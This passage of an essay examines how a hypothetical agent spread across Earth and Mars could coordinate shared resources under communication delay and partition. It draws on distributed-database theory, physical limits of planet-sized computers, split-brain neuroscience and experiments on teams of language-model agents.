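If missions need only part of the fuel, the agent can divide it in advance. Database designers call this *escrow*. Bailis and colleagues give the example of a $100 bank balance divided among five servers, each of which can pay out $20 without contacting the others.

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, turned this idea into a data type called the Bounded Counter. Each replica holds a number of rights to reduce the counter and can transfer them to others:

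rights held = rights created here + rights received − rights sent − rights used

Each site always has a record of the rights it has used or sent away. It may not yet have a record of rights on their way to it, so its count of the rights it holds can be too low but never too high. The sites together therefore cannot use more rights than there are, however late the messages arrive.

Suppose Earth and Mars each start with 50 of the 100 tonnes:

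| Event | Earth may use | Mars may use | In the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Earth uses 30 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Mars uses 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Mars sends Earth the right to 25 | 20 | 15 | 60 |
| The message arrives | 45 | 15 | 60 |

After the third row, a mission that needs 45 tonnes cannot start on either planet, although the tank holds 60, because the quotas divide the fuel between them. Earth can ask Mars for more, but the exchange takes 20 minutes, and neither site can use those 25 tonnes during the transfer. Quotas are useless for a mission that needs the whole tank, because neither site can start it with half a tank.

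Another problem arises when Mars stops responding and Earth wants to reclaim Mars's quota. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, study this problem for teams of AI agents that share a budget. In one of their examples, a coordinator is allowed to authorize two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a while, the coordinator assumes that A has failed and reassigns A's payment to B, which pays again. A's original payment then goes through, so the team has made three payments when only two were allowed.

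Zhu and Wang propose keeping an uncertain payment on record until there is reliable proof of what happened. If no proof ever comes, the money stays blocked permanently. They also show that the quotas have to be exclusive, because if every side of a partition can spend an unassigned unit of the budget, two sides may both spend it.

For the agent, this means Earth cannot safely reclaim Mars's fuel after a long silence unless it can check the tank and block any later orders from Mars. Putting an expiry date on Mars's quota does not solve the problem. If the quota lapses at midnight, Earth knows that Mars will order nothing afterwards, but not how much Mars ordered before. Expiry is enough for something reusable, such as a radio channel, which is free again once Mars stops using it.

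### Following a rule agreed beforehand

The sites can also agree in advance on a rule for who may use the fuel and when. Suppose a tanker refills the reserve at the start of every month. The rule could give the fuel to Earth in odd months and to Mars in even ones. Both sites have a calendar, so the right to the fuel passes between them without a message. A more elaborate rule could use anything both sites can work out for themselves, such as the positions of the planets.

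Such a rule may not suit cases its designers did not foresee. In March, a month assigned to Earth, a settlement on Mars may urgently need fuel that Earth does not plan to use. The designers could add an exception for emergencies on Mars, but then Earth would not know whether Mars had just used the exception. Any exception that depends on news from one planet brings back the original problem.

A rule can also settle in advance which mistake the agent would rather make. For example, a bank may risk an overdraft by letting a disconnected cash machine dispense money. Lee and colleagues note that if the bank allows overdrafts, its branches can add up withdrawals in any order and get the same balance, so they don't need to agree on one. The agent cannot overdraw its fuel in the same way, because the level in a tank cannot fall below zero.

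### Copies that predict each other

Two sites that run the same program will agree without a rule as long as they have the same information, like the drones that each carry a copy of their commander's program. The Mars site could simulate Earth's program instead of asking what Earth will do, and act accordingly.

Unlike a written rule, this lets the copies deal with cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose both sites know that a comet will pass in June and that the agent has the resources for only one mission to it. Each copy can work out which planet should send the mission, and both will reach the same answer. Each must also know which copy it is, because if the program's answer were simply "launch", both would launch.

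The method fails when the copies have different evidence. Suppose Earth takes the action f(s, e), where s is the information both sites share and e is the news only Earth has. The Mars site knows s and the policy f, so it can calculate what Earth would do for every possible e. But it doesn't know the actual e, so it can't predict which of those actions Earth will take. Hellerstein's model treats copies with one shared strategy as a special case of a distributed system, so the limits on distributed systems also apply to them.

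Suppose that each planet independently has a 10% chance each day of an emergency that needs the whole tank within five minutes. If each copy takes the fuel whenever its planet has an emergency, they collide on 1% of days. If Earth owns the fuel, they never collide, but Mars has an emergency it cannot deal with on 10% of days. Both copies can calculate that risking a collision is better unless a collision is more than ten times as bad as one neglected emergency. But when Mars has an emergency, there is a 10% chance that Earth is taking the fuel too. Mars cannot reduce this chance by simulating Earth's copy better, because the simulation cannot show whether Earth has an emergency that day.

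### The decisions that remain

The agent still needs agreement when two parts might make an exclusive and irreversible choice about the same resource or commitment, based on news that only one of them has. If the choice is not exclusive, for instance because there is a second tank, both parts can go ahead. If it is reversible, the agent can make amends afterwards. Hellerstein and Alvaro mention shops that accept an order without checking the stock everywhere, and send the customer an apology and a coupon if the item is sold out. An apology and a coupon would not help a hospital ship that has already set off because it was promised fuel. If both parts know the relevant facts in advance, a rule can settle which of them acts.

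Letting one part decide removes the conflict even in these cases, but the other part then cannot act in time on news it receives. The agent can choose where to accept this loss, and it usually makes sense to give control of each resource to the part most likely to need it urgently.

Decisions that do need agreement are probably a small share of what an agent does, but they may include some of its most important ones, such as launching a ship or signing a treaty. The parts also need to agree on each one only once. Hellerstein shows that if replicas first agree on the order of all commands in a shared log, they can carry out the commands without further coordination. Similarly, once the sites have settled which mission gets the fuel, each can plan its part of the mission, load supplies and report progress without waiting for the others.

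## Whether delay or broken links limit a very large agent

When two parts of an agent need to agree, the messages between them may be too slow or may never arrive. CAP concerns lost messages, while PACELC and the bound r + w ≥ d concern slow ones. Which of the two limits a large agent more depends on how far apart its parts are and how soon they have to act.

### Distance measured in decisions

The table shows how long light takes to cross five distances, and how many decisions fit into that time if each takes 10 milliseconds, a second or a day.

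| Distance | One-way light delay | Decisions of 10 ms | Decisions of 1 second | Decisions of 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a building (100 m) | 0.33 microseconds | 0.00003 | 0.0000003 | almost 0 |
| Halfway round the Earth (20,000 km) | 67 milliseconds | 6.7 | 0.07 | 0.0000008 |
| Earth to Moon (384,000 km) | 1.3 seconds | 130 | 1.3 | 0.000015 |
| Earth to Mars (180 million km) | 10 minutes | 60,000 | 600 | 0.007 |
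| Sun to nearest star (4.24 light-years) | 4.24 years | 13 billion | 130 million | 1,550 |

The last three columns give the size ratio with the length of one decision as the deadline. An agent is very large for a kind of decision if the ratio is above 1. An agent that reaches around the Earth is very large for decisions of 10 milliseconds, but not for decisions of a second. An agent that reaches to the nearest star is very large even for decisions that take a year, and the answer to a question sent from one end arrives eight and a half years later.

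These are minimum delays. Light takes about 50% longer to travel through glass fibre than through a vacuum, so a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth by cable. Relays and queues add more delay.

### The same link as a delay and as a partition

Brewer treats a partition as a failure to communicate within a time limit. Suppose two requests reach the Mars site at noon, while the link to Earth is working. One is to change a ship's course by 12:02, and the other is to produce a mining plan by noon the next day. Nothing Earth sends after noon can arrive by 12:02, so for the course change the link might as well be broken. The same link allows 72 questions and answers, one after another, before the mining plan is due.

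Over many decisions, a slow link is still much better than a broken one, because the Mars site's news from Earth stays about ten minutes old instead of getting steadily older. If both planets commit the fuel at noon, they discover the conflict at 12:10 if the link is working, perhaps early enough to stop one of the missions before launch. If the link is broken, they don't find out until it is restored.

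For less urgent decisions, a break matters only if it lasts longer than the decision can spare. If the Mars site keeps repeating its question until it gets through, it has an answer by the deadline as long as

remaining length of the break + 2d ≤ time until the deadline.

With d = 10 minutes, a decision due in an hour can wait out a 40-minute break in the link, but one due in two minutes can't wait for a message even if the link never breaks.

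### When Mars passes behind the Sun

The real link to Mars has both problems. Radio signals always take minutes to arrive, and the Sun disrupts them when it comes between Earth and Mars. This alignment, called *solar conjunction*, happens about once every 26 months, according to *Sun in the Way Will Affect Mars Missions in April* from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

The length of the interruption varies. JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019) describes how engineers held back commands for 10 days in 2019, and most missions went without commands for 14 days in 2021. For the most recent conjunction, NASA announced that it would have no contact with any Mars mission for 18 days, from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026.

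Part of this silence is deliberate. Hot gas from the Sun can corrupt a radio signal without blocking it completely. JPL's *Mars in a Minute* (2024) explains that a spacecraft can resend missing data later, but a partial command could confuse the spacecraft. Engineers therefore stop sending commands, even though some might get through. In 2019 the Odyssey orbiter still tried to send data home, so the break was more complete from Earth to Mars than from Mars to Earth.

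The spacecraft keep working during each conjunction, following a list of simple tasks that engineers send beforehand. In 2019 the Curiosity rover stopped driving and the InSight lander kept its arm still, but both continued to collect data. This resembles Brewer's advice to restrict risky operations during a partition, except that the engineers knew the date and had prepared for months.

We can use these figures to compare the effects of delay and conjunction on the Earth–Mars agent. Suppose an 18-day break occurs every 26 months, the delay is otherwise always 10 minutes, and decisions on Mars that need an answer from Earth arise at a steady rate.

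| Time until the deadline | Share that delay alone rules out | Further share that conjunction rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | all | none left |
| 1 hour | none | 2.3% |
| 1 day | none | 2.2% |
| 30 days | none | none |

Delay rules out Earth's help with every decision due in less than 20 minutes. For longer deadlines, delay is only an inconvenience, and breaks in the link are the main obstacle unless the deadline is long enough to outlast them. The percentages weight all decisions equally, but for an agent that needed Earth's approval for a rare emergency measure, the 18 days might matter more than thousands of small delays.

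Engineers could also avoid the conjunction break with a relay that shares Earth's orbit but stays 60 degrees ahead of Earth, where it would have a clear view of both planets. At conjunction the planets are about 21 light-minutes apart, near their greatest distance. A signal sent through the relay would take about 27 minutes, so the relay would replace a break of more than two weeks with about six extra minutes of delay. No relay can bring the delay below the 21 minutes that light needs for the direct path.

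### Planet-sized minds

Work on very large minds has concentrated on delay. Sandberg (1999), in *The physics of information processing superobjects*, examined the physical limits on planet-sized computers, which enthusiasts call Jupiter brains. The course notes *Matrioshka Brains*, which draw on this paper, measure the coherence of such a computer by a ratio S, the time a signal needs to cross the computer divided by the time for one calculation. On their figures, S is 1 for a human brain. A system with a high S is "incoherent", meaning that its parts cannot stay synchronized.

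One of Sandberg's designs, called Zeus, is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km. Light takes 60 milliseconds to cross it. If one calculation took a nanosecond, S would be 60 million. Only the outermost 1.35 km of the sphere computes and stores data, and optical links between the processors fill nearly all the rest.

Heat makes such a computer harder to keep compact. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, objected that a computer the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all the power of a star, and that a solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. The alternative is a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computers around a star. The shells have more room to cool, but light takes almost 17 minutes to cross one as wide as Earth's orbit.

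Electronic minds can be far larger than biological ones before delay becomes a problem. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers systems in which a signal can make a round trip between any two elements in less than 10 milliseconds. According to the excerpt in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a biological brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres to meet this limit, while an electronic system could occupy 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 1,050 km across.

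S depends on speed as well as size, so a small computer can have a very high S if it is fast enough. Seth Lloyd of MIT calculated the limits for a one-kilogram computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). If it fills one litre and runs as fast as physics allows, a signal takes about 10 billion times as long to cross it as one of its bits takes to flip. The table of light delays shows roughly the same ratio for an agent that makes decisions in 10 milliseconds and extends to the nearest star.

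Lloyd concludes that such a computer must do most of its work in parallel. Compressing the computer shortens the path its signals travel and makes it better at serial tasks, in which each step needs the result of the one before. The ratio falls to about 1 only when the computer becomes a black hole, with a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres.

These ratios do not translate directly into limits on decisions, because Lloyd compares signal time with the time it takes to flip a single bit, and a decision may need billions of flips. A computer whose parts cannot stay in step from one bit flip to the next can still settle on one plan every second. The calculations show that delay would limit a large computer even if nothing in it ever failed, but they leave out broken links, so they can't show that breaks matter less than delay.

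### How far one experience could stretch

According to several theories of consciousness, an experience is unified only if the parts that produce it influence each other within a short time. Sendall (2026), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, asks what this requirement implies for a system spread over a large distance.

Sendall starts with the smallest set of parts that a theory counts as enough for a unified experience, and in which every part can influence every other. For each pair A and B, let T be the time that passes on A's clock between sending a signal to B and receiving one back. The largest of these round-trip times is Λ. If the theory allows a time window τ for the exchange, the system can be unified only if

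Λ ≤ τ.

When delay pushes Λ above τ, unity fails by what Sendall calls "coherence timeout", although every part still works.

Sendall puts the ceiling on size at cτ, where c is the speed of light. For the windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds that Sendall takes as typical of biology, this gives 30,000 to 150,000 km, which the paper describes as far larger than any system on Earth. But the condition concerns round trips. A signal that has to go out and come back covers twice the distance D between the parts, so

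D ≤ cτ/2.

The limit is therefore 15,000 km for a window of 100 milliseconds and 75,000 km for a window of 500 milliseconds. Some systems on Earth are already too large for the shorter window. Two sites on opposite sides of the planet are 20,000 km apart along the surface, and light takes 133 milliseconds to make the round trip. A straight path through the Earth would be short enough, at 12,700 km, but cables and radio links do not follow that path. The corrected limit matches Bennett's result for parts that all exchange signals directly.

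Sendall also distinguishes two kinds of one-way boundary. A strict boundary, such as the edge of a black hole, makes a return signal physically impossible. An effective boundary lets signals return, but too late or too garbled to complete the exchange within the window. A working link between Earth and Mars would be an effective boundary for any theory with a window shorter than 20 minutes.

The result constrains only theories that tie unity to two-way signalling within a limited time. Sendall lists integrated information theory, global workspace theory and predictive processing as candidates but does not endorse any of them. If unity depends on something else, such as shared memories, the limit does not apply. An artificial mind might also have a much longer window than a brain. With a 20-minute window, a mind spread across two planets 10 light-minutes apart would just meet the condition.

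Even if the condition fails for the whole agent, it may hold within each part, so the Earth site and the Mars site could each have a unified experience. Sendall leaves open whether this would make them two subjects. In either case, the two sites could have the same goals and follow the same plan, because that doesn't require a unified experience across both sites.

### Partitions that never end

The proof of the CAP theorem needs partitions that can last forever, and Kleppmann doubts that ordinary networks have them. But the expansion of the universe can cause such a partition. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines our *event horizon* as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Because the expansion is accelerating, this distance is finite even if the universe lasts forever.

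The horizon is currently at a redshift of about 1.8, or roughly 16 billion light-years away. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image of a small patch of sky, are already beyond it. We can still see them as they were long ago, but a message sent today would never reach them. *La polémica del multiverso* (2020) describes how accelerating expansion eventually leaves regions that can no longer affect each other.

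Two sites can exchange a question and an answer only if they are now less than about 8 billion light-years apart, because the two messages have to cross the gap one after the other. Between about 8 and 16 billion light-years, one site can still send the other a message but will never receive a reply.

If two parts of an agent end up beyond each other's horizon, they cannot keep even an eventually consistent record, because some updates will never arrive. They can keep the goals and rules they had before they separated. Each can also still predict the other from what it already knows, but cannot check those predictions.

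Black holes have horizons too, but these block signals in only one direction. Sendall imagines a system of three connected parts falling into one. Once the innermost part has crossed the horizon, it can still receive signals from the other two but can no longer send signals to them. When all three are inside, they can exchange signals again, but none of their signals can get out.

Gravity holds our galaxy and its nearest neighbours together against the expansion of the universe, so a cosmic horizon would never partition an agent that stayed among them. A larger agent would face such a partition only after a very long time, and its messages would already be taking millions or billions of years to arrive.

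### Slower thought, local decisions and predictable delays

A large agent could lower its size ratio by thinking more slowly. Sandberg's later essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a computer with a radius of 6,000 km could keep its parts synchronized at 25 steps per second. If each step required a question and an answer, the rate would fall to 12.5. By the same reasoning, the Earth–Mars agent could complete one exchange per step if each step took 20 minutes.

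Slower thought does not change external deadlines, however, and it gives a faster rival more time to act between the agent's steps.

Slower thought may also encourage the agent to grow. In one of the essay's examples, a computer that runs at 3% of full speed produces a thousandth of the heat per unit of volume, so it can grow from a radius of 470 metres to 470 km without overheating. Each step then takes about 32 times as long, but the computer is 1,000 times as wide, so its size ratio is about 32 times as high as before. The larger computer can do more total work but is less unified.

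The essay also suggests a hierarchy, in which small groups of parts stay closely synchronized and the groups exchange messages more slowly. For example, the Earth–Mars agent could make decisions that take 10 milliseconds within a single building, a second within one planet, and a day between the planets. Each level would have a size ratio well below 1. The world might seem to move at a comfortable pace to the agent as a whole, but seem almost frozen to its fastest parts.

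A hierarchy can also save time on serial tasks if it keeps each task in one place. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps that alternate between Earth and Mars, and each step needs the previous result. If each crossing takes 10 minutes, the messages alone take almost seven days. If Earth first sends all its data to Mars, the calculation needs only one crossing. This doesn't help if every step needs fresh data from Earth.

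Hierarchies are the most convincing of these replies because most urgent events are local. A fire on Mars needs a quick response on Mars, and the report to Earth can wait. But the upper levels have to give up control over fast decisions. If a local decision uses a resource that another planet may also claim, such as the fuel reserve, the agent still needs to have agreed beforehand on an owner, a quota or a rule for that resource.

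The delay between planets is also predictable, because their orbits determine how far apart they will be. The agent can calculate a signal's minimum travel time years in advance. With good clocks and reliable relays, it can use the timed algorithms of Attiya and Welch, and its parts can gain common knowledge, at least for practical purposes, once the known travel time has passed. This removes the uncertainty about *when* news will arrive, but the Mars site still has to wait to learn what the news is.

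Solar conjunctions are equally predictable, so engineers can prepare spacecraft for them. Unplanned breaks are harder to handle. NASA last heard from its Mars orbiter MAVEN on 6 December 2025. Later that month, the Curiosity rover tried twice to photograph the orbiter along its expected path, without success. Conjunction then interrupted the search for 18 days. Scientific American reports that NASA tried again to restore contact and eventually ended the mission. If MAVEN had held a quota of the agent's fuel, Earth could not have safely reclaimed that quota.

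## What brains and teams of AI agents show

Nobody has built an agent that spans two planets, but some existing agents have parts that communicate poorly or act on outdated information. Surgeons have cut the main link between the two halves of some patients' brains, and engineers run teams of language models that share files and send each other messages. Both cases offer a partial test of what the theorems suggest about larger agents.

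### Cutting the link between the hemispheres

According to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the left and right hemispheres of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Afterwards, each hemisphere still receives touch and sight mainly from the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech.

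These "split-brain" patients seemed so normal that Roger Sperry of Caltech wondered what the corpus callosum was for. *A little history goes a long way* describes how Sperry first cut the corpus callosum in cats and monkeys, along with the crossing of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. An animal could then learn a task with one eye covered and be tested on it with the other eye covered.

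In the 1960s Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues turned to patients. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the classic results. Patients could name an object in their right hand or a picture on the right side of their visual field. If the picture was on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but they could pick out the matching object with their left hand. One patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and could not explain why.

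The patients had most trouble comparing two pictures, one on each side. The speaking hemisphere receives only one of the pictures, so it has the same information whether or not the two match. The Mars site is in the same position when it cannot find out whether Earth has written "taken". It follows from Gilbert and Lynch's argument that a hemisphere with no other source of information can only guess, and many patients do no better than guessing.

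### Why the partition is incomplete

Other results do not fit this account. *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto et al., 2017) reports on two patients who also failed to compare pictures across the two sides. But both could tell that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they recognized what and where it was well above chance. They did this equally well whether they responded with either hand or in speech. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

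de Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of this dispute, discuss three explanations, which may all be partly right. The first is that signals take deeper routes, which the operation leaves intact. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* also attributes the coordination that survives a complete cut to such routes. The second is that each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, although it is unclear whether this is enough to direct a hand.

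The third explanation is *cross-cueing*, in which one hemisphere moves the eyes or face slightly and the other detects the movement. This can work well when there are only a few possible answers. In one experiment, a digit appeared on Joe's left. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until the guess was right. The hemispheres may have been communicating through speech and gesture, though de Haan and colleagues note that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it.

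A split brain is therefore only a partial partition, because some information still gets across. Its unified behavior cannot show that an agent stays coherent without communication. The parts of the Earth–Mars agent also have no shared body to send cues through. They could watch each other through telescopes, but the light would take as long as a radio message.

For very simple signals, we can estimate how much slower the remaining routes are. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* (Westerhausen, 2022) combined 116 measurements from 38 patients who pressed a button as soon as they saw a flash. The table gives the extra time they needed when the flash reached one hemisphere and the other controlled the hand.

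| Group | Extra time for crossing |
|---|---|
| Healthy people | 2.9 ms |
| Front and middle of the corpus callosum cut | 8.8 ms |
| Whole corpus callosum cut | 43.5 ms |
| Whole corpus callosum and smaller links cut | 60.6 ms |

The difference between the last two groups may be due to chance. A complete cut makes the crossing roughly 15 to 20 times slower but does not prevent it. Some researchers think the extra time is how long one hemisphere takes to activate the other, rather than how long a message takes to cross. The patients were also more than 100 milliseconds slower than healthy people when no crossing was necessary, so the slower crossing explains only a small part of their delay.

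A rarer operation, hemispherotomy, comes closer to a true partition. It cuts nearly all of a hemisphere's connections, including those to the senses and muscles. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* reports that a typical pattern of brain activity continues there, but it is not known whether the hemisphere has any experience. The operation cannot test the choice between consistency and availability, because no request reaches the isolated hemisphere and it cannot respond.

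### One centimetre of fibres

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small remaining link between the brain's hemispheres can be enough to prevent disconnection syndrome. The study compared three patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely with a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre at the back. Those fibres mainly connect visual areas, so the researchers expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt.

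In one test, the experimenter touched a finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other. Guessing would succeed 20% to 25% of the time.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
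| LJ | fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT showed no sign of disconnection in any test. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found the same contrast in brain scans. Activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with some fibres left, but not after a complete cut.

All four patients in the behavioral study still had the deeper pathways, so those pathways were not enough on their own. TJ said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, although she could locate touches perfectly with that hand. Bekir and colleagues take their results as evidence against the unified responding that Pinto and colleagues reported, which they suggest was due to cross-cueing. The dispute is hard to settle with so few patients. The two groups also used different tests, and the three patients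 with complete cuts had had at most three years since surgery to learn to compensate.

BT had had about six years to recover. Earlier patients with a similar remnant still had some deficits when researchers tested them within six months, so the brain may need time to reroute signals through the fibres that remain. BT may also have kept more fibres than they did.

A link that has lost most of its capacity is thus very different from one that has lost all of it. The same should be true in a larger agent, at least for short messages. Telling Mars that Earth has taken the fuel takes only one bit, which even a very poor link can carry. But BT's remaining fibres are only a few centimetres long and still fast, so we can't learn from his case how an agent copes with long delays.

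### One mind or two

It is still unclear whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) describes each hemisphere as having its own perceptions, memories and intentions after surgery, and raises the question of whether two minds could share one body, face and voice. Theories of consciousness give different answers. According to de Haan and colleagues, integrated information theory implies two conscious agents, because far more information flows within each hemisphere than between the two. Recurrent processing theory allows for a single mind whose parts exchange little information.

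In one proposed test, a patient silently chooses one of four options by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two choices were unrelated, that would be evidence against a single mind. Matching choices would be harder to interpret, because the hemispheres share a lifetime of memories and habits and might choose alike without communicating, as two copies of the same program would.

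*Visual integration across fixation* describes a split-brain patient who could combine information from the two sides deliberately but no longer did so automatically, and was unaware of the failure. Gilbert and Lynch's time-out protocol has a similar weakness, because the Earth site reads its own copy and gets no warning that an update from Mars is missing.

### Delay in an undamaged brain

Signals also take time to cross a healthy brain. *Interhemispheric Transfer Time Asymmetry of Visual Information Depends on Eye Dominance* measured electrical activity in left-handed people and found average crossing times of about 9 milliseconds over the middle of the head and 22 milliseconds further back. For a response that takes 100 milliseconds, the size ratio is about 0.1 to 0.2, so a human brain is not a very large agent by this measure. But a task that needed ten 22-millisecond crossings in a row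 would take at least 220 milliseconds.

In 1994 James Ringo and colleagues conjectured that this delay is why the hemispheres specialize. Signals take longer to cross a larger brain, so time-critical tasks are faster when each stays within one hemisphere. The Earth–Mars agent saves time in the same way if it moves a long calculation to one planet instead of sending every intermediate result across.

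Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues tested the conjecture on human brain scans twenty years later in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*. In both men and women, larger brains had relatively more connections within the hemispheres and fewer between them. The researchers regard this as confirmation, at least for humans. However, long fibres also take up space and use energy, so a brain that merely kept its wiring short would show the same pattern.

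Comparisons between species give mixed results. *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* notes that about 90% of people are right-handed, whereas rats, mice, cats and dogs show no overall preference for one side, and many more individuals have no preference than among people. This fits the conjecture. Marmosets do not fit it as well, because few adults lack a preference although their brains are much smaller than those of cats.

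*Behavioural laterality in foraging bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* describes dolphins that strongly favor left turns when they dig for food, and links this to their large brains relative to body size. But conduction delay depends on the absolute length of the fibres, so relative brain size is the wrong measure. The study also does not establish how much the dolphins' behavior reflects specialized hemispheres.

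*A causal role for the posterior corpus callosum in bimanual coordination* gives more direct evidence that coordination between hemispheres has drawbacks. It reports an animal experiment in which researchers temporarily blocked fibres at the back of the corpus callosum with an anaesthetic. Movements then began sooner. The researchers attribute this to the loss of inhibiting signals from the other hemisphere, so it is not evidence about how long signals take to travel between hemispheres. With less communication between the hemispheres, two-handed reaches to a shared target became less synchronized, but reaches to separate targets had fewer errors.

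If Ringo's conjecture is right, even a brain with a size ratio well below 1 gains from dividing its work between its halves. An agent with a higher ratio would have a stronger reason to divide its work. The evidence is too weak to show that delay, rather than limits on wiring or something else, produced the division in brains.

### Papers that borrow only CAP's form

Some papers on language models take from CAP only the idea that a system cannot have three good properties at once. In *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, Venugopal (2026) argues that a model cannot be strictly correct, free of bias and decisive all at once when the given facts do not settle the question. For example, a user might ask which of two students should get a scholarship when one has better grades and the other has greater financial need.

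This follows almost directly from the definitions. An unbiased model cannot prefer either student without a justification, and a decisive one must pick a student. The scholarship case involves only one model, with no sites, replicas or lost messages. In the CAP example, the fact that the Mars site needs already exists on Earth and a working link would deliver it, whereas the scholarship case may have no right answer until someone decides whether grades or need should count for more.

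*Model-Native Computing Architecture* also mentions CAP while comparing AI systems to computers, and states that it presents no new experiments. Neither paper provides evidence about how divided agents behave, which would require studies measuring what happens when several models work together.

### Teams that share a set of files

A team of language models resembles a distributed system more closely than a split brain does, because each model has its own context and learns about the others only through messages and shared files. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents programming projects with 20 subtasks each: a mathematics library, a data analysis and a program for drawing graphics. Each team used copies of one model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

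The researchers varied how many subtasks had to wait for others. This limits how much a team can gain even if it coordinates perfectly. If a share p of the work can proceed in parallel, Amdahl's law says that s agents can be at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. For five agents, this is about 3.6 when 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 when 20% is.

In one experiment, a program assigned the subtasks in advance. In the other, the agents chose their own subtasks and coordinated by message.

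| Median | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Gap between the slowest agent and the average, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that organized themselves were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, and attempted subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. In one run, three agents saw that the first subtask was free and claimed it in the same round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. All three had the same up-to-date list, but, like the two planets that both read "free", they had no single operation for checking that a subtask was free and claiming it.

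They also sent more messages, and the number grew with the size of the team. Five agents form ten pairs, but a leader needs links to only four others. In many rounds, agents talked without completing anything. In one run, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and some only congratulated a teammate.

Teams whose agents chose their own work had one advantage over teams with fixed assignments. When an agent was slow, the others could take over unfinished subtasks instead of waiting.

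The comparison favors advance assignment, because the program had access to every dependency and gave each chain of dependent subtasks to a single agent. But Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that took too long and excluded those that still did not finish. Only the self-organizing teams had such runs, so the table may understate their difficulties.

These experiments show that parts with the same goal can interfere with each other even when messages arrive almost instantly. A larger agent would face the same problem and need more time to correct each conflict. The experiments do not test CAP, because no link failed in them.

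### A shared plan

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes LATTE, a system designed to combine the strengths of both arrangements. Its agents share a graph of all subtasks that shows which depend on which and who is working on each. Any agent can propose a new subtask or claim one that is ready. A lead agent oversees the graph, and the system processes changes one at a time, so two agents cannot claim the same subtask.

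The researchers ran 300 trials with teams of five on data analysis, debugging and extending a program library. The table compares LATTE with two of the other arrangements.

| Average per trial | LATTE | Leader assigns the work | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites of a teammate's work | 4.3 | 22.8 | 35.4 |
| Simultaneous writes to one function | 1.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Messages | 20.4 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
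| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 74% |

LATTE's advantages over teams without a leader in accuracy and time (3.5 minutes against 3.7) may be due to chance. Its clearest benefit was less wasted work, since it used about a third as many tokens as those teams (148,000 against 419,000).

LATTE also dealt better with slow members. If an agent made no progress for several rounds, the lead could return its subtask to the pool, and did so in 36% of trials. Agents finished a subtask in 39 seconds on average, compared with 76 seconds in teams whose graph could not change. Reassigning a subtask is fairly safe because the team can discard duplicate code. Earth cannot reclaim Mars's fuel quota as easily, because Mars may already have burned the fuel.

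LATTE's tasks were all programming work that divides naturally into parts, and the team size never changed. The graph is also a central record, which is quick to consult when every agent can reach it immediately. If the graph were on Earth, an agent on Mars would have as much trouble claiming a subtask as it has claiming fuel that Earth owns. LATTE shows that good coordination is worthwhile when messages are fast, but not how much of it an agent should keep when they are slow.

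### Acting on an old read

A consistent answer can also go out of date while an agent is thinking about it. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) imagines an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent books the old date, although every part of the system has worked as intended.

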